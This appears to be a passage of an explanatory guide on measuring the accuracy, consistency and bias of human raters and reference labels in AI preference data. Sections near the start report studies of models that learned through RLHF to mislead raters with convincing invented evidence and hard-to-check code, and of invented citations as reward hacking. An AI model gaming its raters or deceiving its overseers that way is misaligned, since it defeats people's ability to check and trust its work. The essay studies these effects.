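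Morabito and colleagues conclude that public leaderboards partly measure expectations too. Their experiment doesn't test this directly, because participants rated a named model after a whole session, while Arena's users choose between two anonymous responses. Expectations could still affect Arena's votes if users recognise a model by its style. The finding applies more directly to satisfaction surveys and in-app ratings, where people know which product they are using.

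### When models learn the cues

The lens model treats a cue's value as a fact about a particular set of responses, and training can change that value. If raters reward answers that cite sources, a developer who trains on their verdicts may get a model that adds citations whether or not they support its claims. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes invented citations as an unusually clear case of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a stand-in for the real goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Raters can tell whether sources support an answer only by checking them, a time-consuming step that developers skip when they collect preferences.

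Hosking and colleagues found early signs that training with RLHF makes models sound more assertive. Assertive responses tended to get higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose responses scored equally well. The researchers called this evidence preliminary because the models differed in many other ways.

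Findeis (2026), in *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, developed tools to find out which traits people reward when they choose between responses. One, Inverse Constitutional AI, looks for written principles that would explain a set of verdicts. Another, Feedback Forensics, measures which traits of style, tone and character the verdicts encourage. The rewarded traits differed between uses, and between experts, other people and AI judges. A developer who collects verdicts from one group may therefore train a model to suit that group's taste.

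*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on models that learn to exploit raters' cues. The experiment compared people's verdicts on two small models before and after RLHF. In the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They could see the passage and the model's argument for its choice. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

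RLHF barely improved the models' answers, but people approved of them more often and made more mistakes:

| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, votes from Arena | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

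In the first row, people ended up doing worse than chance. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs, so neither group had become lazier.

After RLHF, the reading model's arguments lacked some of the usual warning signs. Earlier arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. The later arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which some incorrect programs passed. Wen and colleagues had rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot had shown that people usually wrote only a few simple tests.

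### A dispute over the experiment

Wen and colleagues presented their result as a side effect of ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) disputed this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* after examining the code. During training, the program cut the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), to 482. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether the argument was correct.

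The critics repeated the training that used Arena votes, this time with the full passages and a newer model that reasoned before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model had not improved. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but unlike in the original setup, its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. The shortened passages therefore explain why the model failed to learn the right answers, but the critics go too far when they blame the whole effect on missing information, because the older model or the lack of reasoning may also have contributed.

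Wen and colleagues replied in a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They said that many companies shorten texts to save computing power, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. The critics answered that the original paper had not mentioned these choices.

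Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the experiment or retrain the other two versions. They also said they would be somewhat surprised if similar problems explained most of the programming result. Their criticism casts doubt on how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, but not on the finding that people with a few minutes to decide accepted more wrong answers when the arguments were more coherent and the obvious mistakes were gone.

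### Bias or preference

Raters are right to give weight to some cues. A longer legal document, for example, may cover an argument that a shorter one leaves out. Other cues are part of what people want. Findeis points out that users care about the style and tone of a response as well as its correctness, and preferring a friendly answer is not a mistake.

Whether a cue biases a verdict depends on what the rater has to decide. A rater may reasonably enjoy an answer more because of its confident tone, but that tone is poor evidence that the answer is true if the model sounds just as confident when it is wrong. When raters choose only which response is "better", their verdicts mix these two judgements.

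When there is a right answer, researchers can check whether a rater gives too much weight to a cue such as length. Suppose she gives many answers an 80% chance of being right. If 70% of the long ones and 85% of the short ones turn out to be right, she trusts length too much. Picking the longer of two answers more often than it is right would not prove this, because if the longer answer is right 60% of the time and she has nothing else to go on, she does best by picking it every time.

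When there is no right answer, researchers can change the cue and keep everything else the same, but this is difficult to do. Hosking and colleagues' instruction to write cautiously also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so they had to leave refusals out of their main comparison. To study length, a researcher could instead write two versions of a response with the same information and ask people which they prefer, then tell them that the longer version adds no information and let them choose again. People who switch to the shorter version were probably treating length as a sign of useful content, while those who still choose the longer one may like the fuller style.

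A model's name can be a useful cue, since the better models in Morabito and colleagues' experiment did help people produce better work. But if the ratings are meant to show which model is better, a rater who relies on the name lets the old ranking influence the new one. Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding the name or, where that is impossible, asking people what they expect before they start and taking their answers into account.

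## Measuring one rater's accuracy, consistency and calibration

Employers often measure a rater only by the share of her verdicts that match the reference labels. This score mixes her ability to tell good responses from bad with her readiness to use each label. It also leaves out how sure she was and whether she would give the same verdict again. Other measures can separate these things, but any measure that relies on reference labels assumes they are right. Mistakes in those labels usually make a good rater look worse.

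### Skill and cut-off

Suppose two raters, Maya and Tom, each judge 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses. Maya flags 80 of the harmful responses and 30 of the harmless ones. Tom flags 60 harmful and 10 harmless ones. Each is right 150 times out of 200, but Tom misses twice as many harmful responses as Maya, and Maya flags three times as many harmless ones as Tom.

Signal detection theory assumes that each response gives the rater an impression of how harmful it is, and that she flags the response if the impression is stronger than her cut-off. Harmful responses usually give a stronger impression than harmless ones, but the impressions overlap, so any cut-off produces some mistakes. Flagging a harmful response is called a hit, and flagging a harmless one is called a false alarm. *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience* explains that researchers can infer how much a rater's impressions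 of the two groups overlap from how often she makes hits and false alarms.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the standard formulas:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false-alarm rate})]$$

The function $z$ turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The first score, $d'$, measures skill as the distance between the average impressions that harmful and harmless responses give. A rater who guesses scores 0. The second score, $c$, measures the rater's cut-off and is negative for a rater who flags readily and positive for one who needs more evidence.

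| | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 75% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Tom | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 75% | 1.53 | 0.51 |

Tom seems slightly better than Maya at recognising harm, but he needs much more evidence before he flags a response. If he used Maya's cut-off with his current skill, he would flag about 82 harmful responses and 27 harmless ones, catching more harmful responses than Maya does with fewer false alarms. He therefore needs different advice than a rater who can't recognise the harm.

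Tom's apparent advantage in skill may be luck, however. With 100 responses of each kind, the gap of 0.17 in $d'$ has a standard error of about 0.29, so it could easily vanish on another test. The gap of 0.67 in $c$ has a standard error of only 0.14, so the employer can be confident that the two use different cut-offs.

Raising a rater's cut-off reduces false alarms but increases misses. The cut-off differs from the threshold in the drift-diffusion model, which trades speed for accuracy.

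The best cut-off depends on how common harmful responses are and how much each mistake costs:

$$c_{\text{best}} = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\text{share harmless} \times \text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{share harmful} \times \text{cost of a miss}}\right)$$

If one response in ten is harmful and both mistakes are equally bad, Tom should raise his cut-off to about 1.43 and flag very little. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, that offsets the rarity of harmful responses, and his best cut-off is 0. If an employer never tells raters how bad a miss is, they have to guess where the cut-off should be.

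Accuracy also changes with the mix of responses, even if a rater's hit and false-alarm rates stay the same. On a set of 20 harmful and 180 harmless responses, Maya's accuracy would be 71% and Tom's 87%, but their $d'$ and $c$ would not change.

The formulas for $d'$ and $c$ assume that the impressions vary equally within both groups. This may be wrong for harm, since harmful responses can range from open threats to subtle manipulation while most harmless ones are plainly harmless. In that case, a rater's $d'$ would change even if she only moved her cut-off, and her employer might mistake this for a change in skill.

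On a small test, a rater may catch every harmful response. Her hit rate is then 1, and $z(1)$ is infinite. *Mistaking imagination for reality*, a study of perception, adds half a response to the relevant count in such cases. Another common correction adds half a response to every count, which turns 10 out of 10 into 10.5 out of 11. Under that rule, a rater who catches every harmful response gets a $z$ of 1.69 if there are 10 of them and 2.58 if there are 100, so her score depends on the length of the test.

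Short tests also make it hard to rank people. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), participants judged whether each of 18 videos was AI-generated or made by people. Their accuracy averaged 62% and ranged from 22% to 100%, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. If everyone had been equally skilled, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 11 points. Participants' $c$ values averaged 0.02, almost neutral, but had a standard deviation of 0.41, so some participants probably leaned towards "AI" and others towards "human".

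*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) shows why it helps to measure both $d'$ and $c$. Analysts' $d'$ rose by 0.36 after training, while $c$ moved only 0.12 towards "AI", a shift small enough to be due to chance. The training therefore seems to have improved their skill rather than just making them answer "AI" more often, which was a risk because the trainers showed them 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones.

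A rater's skill and cut-off can also depend on the material. In *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025), people leaned towards calling content human-made, especially social media posts, and they were much better at spotting some types of AI content than others. A rater who is good at recognising toxic language may be poor at recognising dangerous chemistry, and a single score would not show the difference.

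### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters can agree often just because both use the same label most of the time. Suppose they read the same 200 responses, and each marks 180 as safe and 20 as unsafe. They agree on 170, or 85%. If each had chosen 20 responses at random to mark as unsafe, they would still have agreed on 82% on average, with both saying "safe" on 81% and "unsafe" on 1%.

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

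$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}} = \frac{0.85-0.82}{1-0.82} = 0.17$$

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The low score here reflects a real problem, because one rater marked 20 responses as unsafe and the other marked only five of those as unsafe. If both raters had marked half the responses as unsafe, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70.

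An employer can also calculate kappa between a rater and the reference labels, but the result depends on the share of harmful responses as well as the rater's skill. On the balanced test, Maya and Tom both have a kappa of 0.50. On the set with 20 harmful and 180 harmless responses, Maya's falls to 0.24 and Tom's to 0.41, although neither has become worse at recognising harm. A rater's kappa on one project is therefore a poor guide to how they will do on another where that share is different.

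### Stated confidence

If raters say how likely each verdict is to be right, an employer can check their confidence as well as their accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Ana, the rater who said she was 90% sure of each of ten verdicts and got eight right, has a Brier score of 0.17:

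$$\frac{8 \times (1-0.9)^2 + 2 \times (0-0.9)^2}{10} = 0.17$$

If she had said 80% each time, she would have scored 0.16. The two mistakes account for nearly all of her actual score, because squaring gives confident errors much more weight.

Ana gave the same probability every time, so her confidence could not help anyone find her mistakes. A more useful rater is surer of some verdicts than others. Suppose another rater gives 100 verdicts at three levels of confidence:

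| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| 80% | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| 95% | 20 | 16 | 80% |

A calibration curve plots the first column against the last. A perfectly calibrated rater is right 80% of the time when she is 80% confident, and likewise at every other level, so her curve follows the diagonal. This rater's curve starts on the diagonal and falls below it as her confidence rises, so she is overconfident when she feels sure.

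Her Brier score is 0.2205. A rater with the same accuracy who always reported 68% confidence would score slightly better, at 0.2176. Her confidence does help to separate her right verdicts from her wrong ones, but her overconfidence worsens her score by more than that information improves it. If the employer reads her "80%" as 70% and her "95%" as 80%, her score improves to 0.2120 with the same verdicts.

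Each point on the curve needs enough verdicts. A rater who is right 80% of the time would get 28 or fewer of 40 verdicts right about 9% of the time, so the middle point could be low by chance. The last point is stronger evidence, because a rater who is right 95% of the time would get 16 or fewer of 20 right less than 2% of the time.

### Judging the same item again

Many preference tasks have no right answer to score against, but having a rater judge the same item twice can still measure consistency. In the three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the ten participants preferred the same answer again in 34 of the 46 comparisons where they had first called it "much better" and in 17 of the 29 where they had first called it "slightly better".

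With samples this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 84% for strong preferences and from about 40% to 75% for slight ones. Even these ranges are too narrow, because verdicts from the same person are not independent. The measure also ignores changes in strength, so moving from "slightly better" to "much better" counts as consistent. Moving to "about the same" counts as inconsistent, although it is a smaller change than switching to the other answer.

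Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so the rater is less likely to remember the first verdict. They say each rater needs at least 15 to 20 repeats. That may be enough to find someone who answers at random, but it gives only a rough estimate for everyone else. A rater who gives the same verdict on 16 of 20 repeats could have a true consistency of 58% to 92%. For 80 of 100 repeats, the range narrows to 71–87%.

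Repeats are cheap on a large project. In the researchers' example, five raters each judge 2,000 items at $0.50 an item. Repeating 5% of the items gives each rater 100 repeats and adds $250 to the $5,000 budget.

### Four explanations for inconsistency

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters often give a score without having a stable preference. They draw on survey research, including a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to many policy questions at different times were almost unrelated. People may answer to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant.

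To see what inconsistency looks like in AI training data, the researchers examined 44 cases in PRISM where a rater had scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They sorted the cases into four kinds:

| Kind of response | What the rater is doing | Cases | Example, with both scores | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Giving a score without having an opinion | 25 | A correct answer about burying a geocache: 89, 15 | Leave it out or give it less weight |
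| Constructed preference | Forming an opinion on the spot from whatever comes to mind | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87, 54 | Ask the question more carefully |
| Measurement artefact | Misreading the response or misunderstanding the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47, 1 | Fix the form or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | Expressing a real view, perhaps an unsettled one | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political opinion about insurrection: 63, 85 | Use it for training |

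The researchers chose these cases because the scores were inconsistent, so the table cannot show how common each kind is in PRISM as a whole, and stable preferences would hardly appear in it. They also found that about 20% of closely matching items had scores at least 15 points apart, which is the closest they come to an overall rate. That figure covers 136 pairs, but only 65 had both the same prompt and the same response. In most of the others, the rater had scored two different responses to the same prompt, and one may have deserved a higher score.

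Sorting the cases also required guesswork, because the researchers could not observe what raters were thinking. The geocache scores, for example, might equally come from a rater who misread the answer once. The researchers asked whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the content, and they classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this pattern as evidence for their categories, but it partly results from their method, because the type of content was one of their sorting criteria.

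### The same request in different words

A rater may also change her verdict because of wording that should not matter. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent, and compared the harm scores each rater gave to the two prompts in each pair. The scores differed by no more than 15 points on the 100-point scale in 70.8% of the 281 comparisons, and by more than 30 points in 16.7%.

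The result varied greatly between pairs. Only 5% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart on two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. The figure was 22.2% for two questions about reverse-engineering software and 24.2% for the two requests to override a nuclear reactor's controls.

The reactor prompts may not be fully equivalent. Raters gave the first an average of 79.6 and the second 64.7, perhaps because "rapidly increase reactivity, ignoring alarms" sounds more like sabotage than a plan to "maximize reactor power output". A rater who scored the second lower may have noticed a real difference in apparent intent. The software pair is better evidence of unstable judgement. Its averages were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3, so some raters must have scored the second prompt higher and others lower. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and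 Ghafouri and colleagues say independent checks would make the results more convincing.

Raters in PluriHarms never scored identical prompts twice, so we can't tell how much of the 16.7% comes from the wording and how much would have appeared if they had scored the same text again. The researchers' own survey had only 15 participants, too few to settle this. About 13% of them shifted by 15 points or more on at least one pair of equivalent prompts.

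The researchers also compared four pairs in which one prompt seemed clearly worse. In 31 of 392 comparisons (7.9%), the rater scored the milder prompt over 15 points higher for harm. One rater gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. Ghafouri and colleagues suspect a non-attitude but acknowledge that the rater may have misunderstood the scale.

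### Inattention as an explanation

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against inattention as the cause of raters' inconsistency. They say that PluriHarms had already excluded people who failed attention checks, and that the remaining raters judged the clear cases sensibly. Inattention, they argue, should have affected the clear cases as well as the reworded ones. They add that in PRISM, the kind of inconsistency depended on the type of content, which inattention would not explain.

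The reply makes it unlikely that the raters ignored the task altogether, but it does not rule out occasional lapses. A skimming rater can still see that a question about an executive's degree is harmless, but to judge the reactor prompts she has to work out what someone could do with the answer. Partial attention would therefore affect the hard prompts most. The argument from PRISM is even weaker, because the researchers had used the type of content to classify the inconsistencies.

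Age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the raters' inconsistency, so an employer would have to test each rater's work instead of screening people by background.

### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistency affects the labels a group produces. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how widely each rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided that variation by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores varied about as much within a theme as in a random set.

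Raters with lower ratios, who were more consistent, gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. According to the main text, when the researchers removed the raters with high ratios and took the majority verdict of five people, the label changed between harmful and harmless for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix reports that 17 prompts changed when only the more consistent raters voted and 11 changed when only the less consistent ones did. The 18.6% may combine both sets of changes, in which case removing the inconsistent raters alone changed fewer labels.

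The ratio is also a doubtful measure of inconsistency, because it doesn't use repeated items. A rater who gives 20 to a mild question about drugs and 90 to a dangerous one varies more within that theme than a rater who gives both 90, but may be the more careful judge. The filter may favour people who call everything in a sensitive theme harmful, which would lower the group's cut-off for harm without necessarily making its labels more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

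### Changes in a rater over time

Random inconsistency partly averages out over many verdicts, but a steady change in one direction does not. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that lasting psychological strain could cause such a change. They predict that distressed raters will increasingly prefer responses that comfort the user immediately and unconditionally and delay any practical advice. The strain could come from disturbing prompts in the preference task or carry over from other work, such as labelling violent content.

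In one example, strain affects 20% of verdicts and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response in those cases. That response's share of all verdicts then rises by 3 points, for instance from 50% to 53%. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove the shift. It might not make the estimate much more precise either, because the verdicts of people who share an employer, a schedule and the same disturbing material may change together. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and their verdicts have a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

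These numbers are illustrative. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where reports describe repeated exposure to abusive material, high workloads and little mental health support. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit with testable predictions, but do not claim direct evidence that strain has changed the verdicts of people who compare chatbot answers.

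The proposed pilot study would compare three public versions of one model at successive stages of training. It would test whether researchers can reliably measure features such as early reassurance in the model's responses, but it could not show that distressed raters caused those features. A direct test would need company records of what each rater saw and how her verdicts changed. The hypothesis would look weaker if verdicts stayed stable after researchers accounted for changes in the prompts, models and instructions.

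An employer could look for drift in a rater's standard by giving her the same items at intervals and recording the direction of each change in her verdicts. If she reverses 20 verdicts, random inconsistency should produce about ten changes each way. If 17 of the 20 changes favour the more comforting response, her standard has probably shifted. The employer would still need to find out why, since new instructions or a better understanding of the task could have the same effect.

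### Why a consistent rater can be wrong

A rater who calls every response harmless is perfectly consistent and misses every harmful one. Another rater may make a less extreme mistake every time because she misunderstands the rubric or trusts a misleading cue. Showing her the same items again would not reveal the problem, because she would apply the same wrong standard.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, raters agreed with each other only weakly about similarity of meaning but better about similarity of form, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61 for form. They were about equally consistent with themselves on both, repeating their exact score in 19 of 24 cases for meaning and 18 of 24 for form.

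AI judges can be more consistent than people. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people and a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, each assessed the same 50 research papers twice. The model repeated its judgements more reliably, but the researchers warn that it could be repeating the same bias.

Consistency does put an upper limit on accuracy. Suppose a rater answers yes-or-no questions and repeats a share $C$ of her verdicts. If she doesn't remember her first answers and $C$ is at least one half, then:

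$$\text{accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \sqrt{2C-1}\right)$$

A rater who gives the same verdict on 82% of repeated items can be right at most 90% of the time, because whenever she gives two different answers to the same question, one of them must be wrong. If she remembers some of her first answers, her measured consistency will be too high and the true limit on her accuracy will be lower. A rater who is 100% consistent could have any accuracy from 0 to 100%. An employer can therefore use repeated items to identify an unreliable rater without knowing any of the right answers, but needs right answers to confirm that a rater is accurate.

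## How reference labels are made and how often they are wrong

Labellers, the people who make reference labels, make mistakes too. Having several labellers label the same item removes many careless mistakes, but mistakes they share tend to remain.

### One expert

The quickest method is to ask one expert to label each item, but this gives no way to spot the expert's mistakes. In *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a project on AI-written weather reports, three meteorologists decided whether a report supported, refuted or was neutral about each of 100 claims. They often disagreed, although they all used the same definitions. If the researchers had asked only one of them, the labels would have depended partly on which one they chose.

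Some of this disagreement comes from unclear instructions. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test for reward models that handle both images and text, used experts who earned $250 an hour. In pilot studies, the experts agreed unanimously on the correctness of 61% of responses. Unanimous agreement rose to 75% after the researchers told them to look for omissions as well as errors and to concentrate on major problems.

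Labels can also depend on who does the labelling. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained in-house labellers and members of the public compared the same 209 pairs of responses. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and chose opposite winners on 4.5%. On the rest, one group called a tie and the other picked a winner.

### Objective checks and planted flaws

Labellers can check some answers instead of relying on their impressions. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) required labellers to check factual claims with a search engine and to have an AI model run any code, though the labellers still made the final decision.

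To test this procedure, the researchers trained reward models on labels made in three ways. The original reward model scored 71.0 on average across several benchmarks. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score to 71.4. Adding guidance on what to look for raised it to 72.1, and adding both guidance and tools raised it to 74.2. Each method used a different set of items, which alone could change scores by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain of 0.4 points may be due to chance, but the 2.1-point gain from adding tools is too large to be explained this way.

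An objective check can still fail if the test is too easy, the official answer is wrong or the labeller compares the answers carelessly. In *Knowing Before Saying* (2025), people and GPT-4o mini each compared a model's solutions to maths problems with the reference answers. Their verdicts matched on 90.9% to 94.8% of the solutions, depending on the dataset, so at least one of them was wrong on the other 5.2% to 9.1%.

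Researchers can also plant a flaw in a copy of a good response, so they know which version should be worse. For some of its pairs, *Multimodal RewardBench* kept only responses that experts judged fully correct and paired each with a deliberately incorrect one. The label can still be wrong if the experts missed a mistake in the original or if the planted change did no harm. Deleting a sentence from a story may improve it. Planted flaws may also be easier to spot than the mistakes models make on their own, so a rater who finds them all could still do badly on ordinary responses.

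### Votes, discussion and adjudication

In a majority vote, the most common label becomes the reference label and, as Kraus and Kroll note, researchers discard the others. This removes one person's mistake but keeps a mistake that most people make.

Labellers can also discuss their disagreements. For *Value Imprint* (2024), five researchers identified the human values expressed in 6,501 examples from HH-RLHF, an early preference dataset from Anthropic. They first labelled 200 examples independently and reached a Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, of 0.85. Later, they settled differences by talking them through, revising the definitions or asking a third person. Discussion helps when one person has noticed something the others missed, but a confident colleague can also talk the group into a mistake. Recording everyone's first label preserves evidence of the disagreement.

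In adjudication, a third person decides the items on which two labellers disagree. This saves time, but the adjudicator never sees the items on which both made the same mistake. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing AI judges, has a similar limitation. People reviewed only the records in which an AI judge had reported at least one error, so the dataset can be used to measure how often the judges raise false alarms but not how many errors they miss.

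Some labellers check existing labels. In *VerifyBench* (2025), they received answers marked as correct or incorrect and changed any marks they thought were wrong. This is faster than labelling each answer from scratch, but a hurried labeller may accept a plausible mistake.

### What agreement implies about error

Suppose each labeller gets a share $\varepsilon$ of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

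$$\text{agreement} = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2$$

A majority of three is wrong when at least two of them are wrong:

$$\text{majority error} = 3\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon^3$$

| Each labeller's error rate | Two labellers agree | Majority of three is wrong | Majority of five is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 15% | 74.5% | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 15.6% | 10.4% |

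If each labeller is wrong 15% of the time, a unanimous verdict from three labellers is wrong about 0.5% of the time. A 2–1 verdict is wrong 15% of the time, the same as one labeller's verdict, because the dissenting vote cancels out one of the other two.

Two labellers and an equally fallible adjudicator have the same 6.1% error rate as a majority vote of three labellers, but need only 2.3 verdicts per item on average. Even a perfect adjudicator would leave 2.25% of labels wrong, because both labellers made the same mistake on those items.

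The calculation also works in reverse. If labellers are right more often than wrong, their error rate is:

$$\varepsilon = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-\sqrt{2 \times \text{agreement} - 1}\right)$$

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that labellers on an early project that trained models to follow instructions agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. That implies each labeller was wrong about 16% of the time. On an earlier summarisation project, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. If both groups were equally likely to make mistakes, each was wrong about 13% of the time, but if the researchers were always right, the labellers were wrong 23% of the time.

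### When the assumptions fail

These figures assume that every question has one right answer, all labellers are equally accurate, and their errors are independent. When people can reasonably prefer different responses, disagreement does not show that anyone made a mistake.

When labellers differ in accuracy, their majority vote can be less accurate than the best labeller. If one expert is wrong 5% of the time and two others are each wrong 20% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 5.6% of the time, so using the best expert alone would be slightly more accurate.

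Shared errors are harder to detect and outvote than independent ones. Suppose labellers are wrong on 5% of easy items and 55% of hard ones, perhaps because a confident falsehood misleads most people. If a fifth of the items are hard, the average error rate is 15%, but two labellers agree 82.5% of the time, compared with 74.5% if their errors were independent. The formula would then give an error rate of about 10%. A majority of three is wrong 12.1% of the time, twice the figure for independent errors, and adding two more people lowers it only to 12.0%.

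Real votes show signs of shared errors. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), three AI judges compared corrected versions of sentences, and four people judged 100 of the pairs. Where the people reached a consensus, they agreed with the judges' unanimous verdicts on 24 of 31 pairs and with their 2–1 verdicts on 11 of 19. Unanimous verdicts seem more reliable, though the samples are too small to be sure. Three judges who erred independently would rarely all be wrong on the same pair, so the seven mismatches with unanimous verdicts suggest that the judges shared some mistakes, the people did, or some pairs had no clear winner.

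One mistake can also make many labels wrong. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) examines a system in which a language model describes each prompt, such as whether it asks for actionable steps, and fixed rules then help turn the description into labels. Anyone can reproduce the labels from the record, but an error in the description can affect the label of every response to that prompt.

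Published agreement figures can also be misleading, because researchers may calculate them after removing disagreements. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five people compared each pair of responses on a six-point scale. The researchers kept the three verdicts closest to one another and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two points. Agreement among the remaining verdicts was 0.890 on weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises larger disagreements more. The researchers acknowledge that the filtering contributed to this score.

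If five people answered a yes-or-no question by flipping coins, at least three would always give the same answer, so keeping the three answers that agree most would produce perfect agreement by chance. Filtering has a weaker effect on a six-point scale, but it still inflates agreement. Without such filtering, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, the predecessor of HelpSteer3. The HelpSteer2 figure is not directly comparable because it comes from separate scores for each response.

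### Weighting labellers with the Dawid–Skene method

A majority vote gives a careless labeller as much influence as a careful one. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate each labeller's error rate without knowing any of the right answers. *DAiSEE* (2016), a video dataset that used the method, describes its four steps: estimate the right labels, use them to calculate each labeller's error rate, use those rates to estimate the labels again, and repeat until the results settle.

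Suppose Ada, Ben and Cal label ten responses:

| Responses | Ada | Ben | Cal | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | harmful | harmful | harmful |
| 2 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 3, 4 | harmful | safe | harmful | harmful |
| 5 | safe | harmful | safe | safe |
| 6, 7 | harmful | harmful | safe | harmful |
| 8, 9 | safe | safe | harmful | safe |
| 10 | harmful | safe | safe | safe |

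1. **Guess the labels.** The majority verdicts in the last column serve as a first guess.
2. **Estimate the error rates.** Ada disagrees with the majority once, Ben three times and Cal four times, so their estimated error rates are 10%, 30% and 40%.
3. **Re-weight the verdicts.** Ada is nine times as likely to be right as wrong. The figures for Ben and Cal are 2.33 and 1.5, which multiply to 3.5. On response 10, Ada's verdict outweighs the other two by 9 to 3.5, so the probability that the response is harmful is 72% and its label changes. The other nine labels stay the same.
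4. **Repeat.** Measured against the new labels, Ada's error rate is 0%, Ben's is 40% and Cal's is 50%. Using these rates changes no more labels, so the process stops.

This example simplifies the method by giving each person a single error rate and treating a 72% probability as certain. The full version keeps the probabilities and estimates separate error rates for harmful and safe responses, so it can allow for someone who calls too many responses harmful. In this example, it also changes the label of response 10, with a first estimate of 62.5%. Ten items are far too few for reliable estimates, and a labeller with no apparent errors would get unlimited weight unless the researchers adjusted the counts.

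*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method when labellers make different kinds of errors. It also describes an extension called GLAD, which accounts for the difficulty of each item. The probability that a labeller is right is $1/(1+e^{-\alpha\beta})$, where $\alpha$ is the labeller's ability and $\beta$ is how easy the item is. A labeller with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when $\beta$ is 1 but only 55% of the time when it is 0.1.

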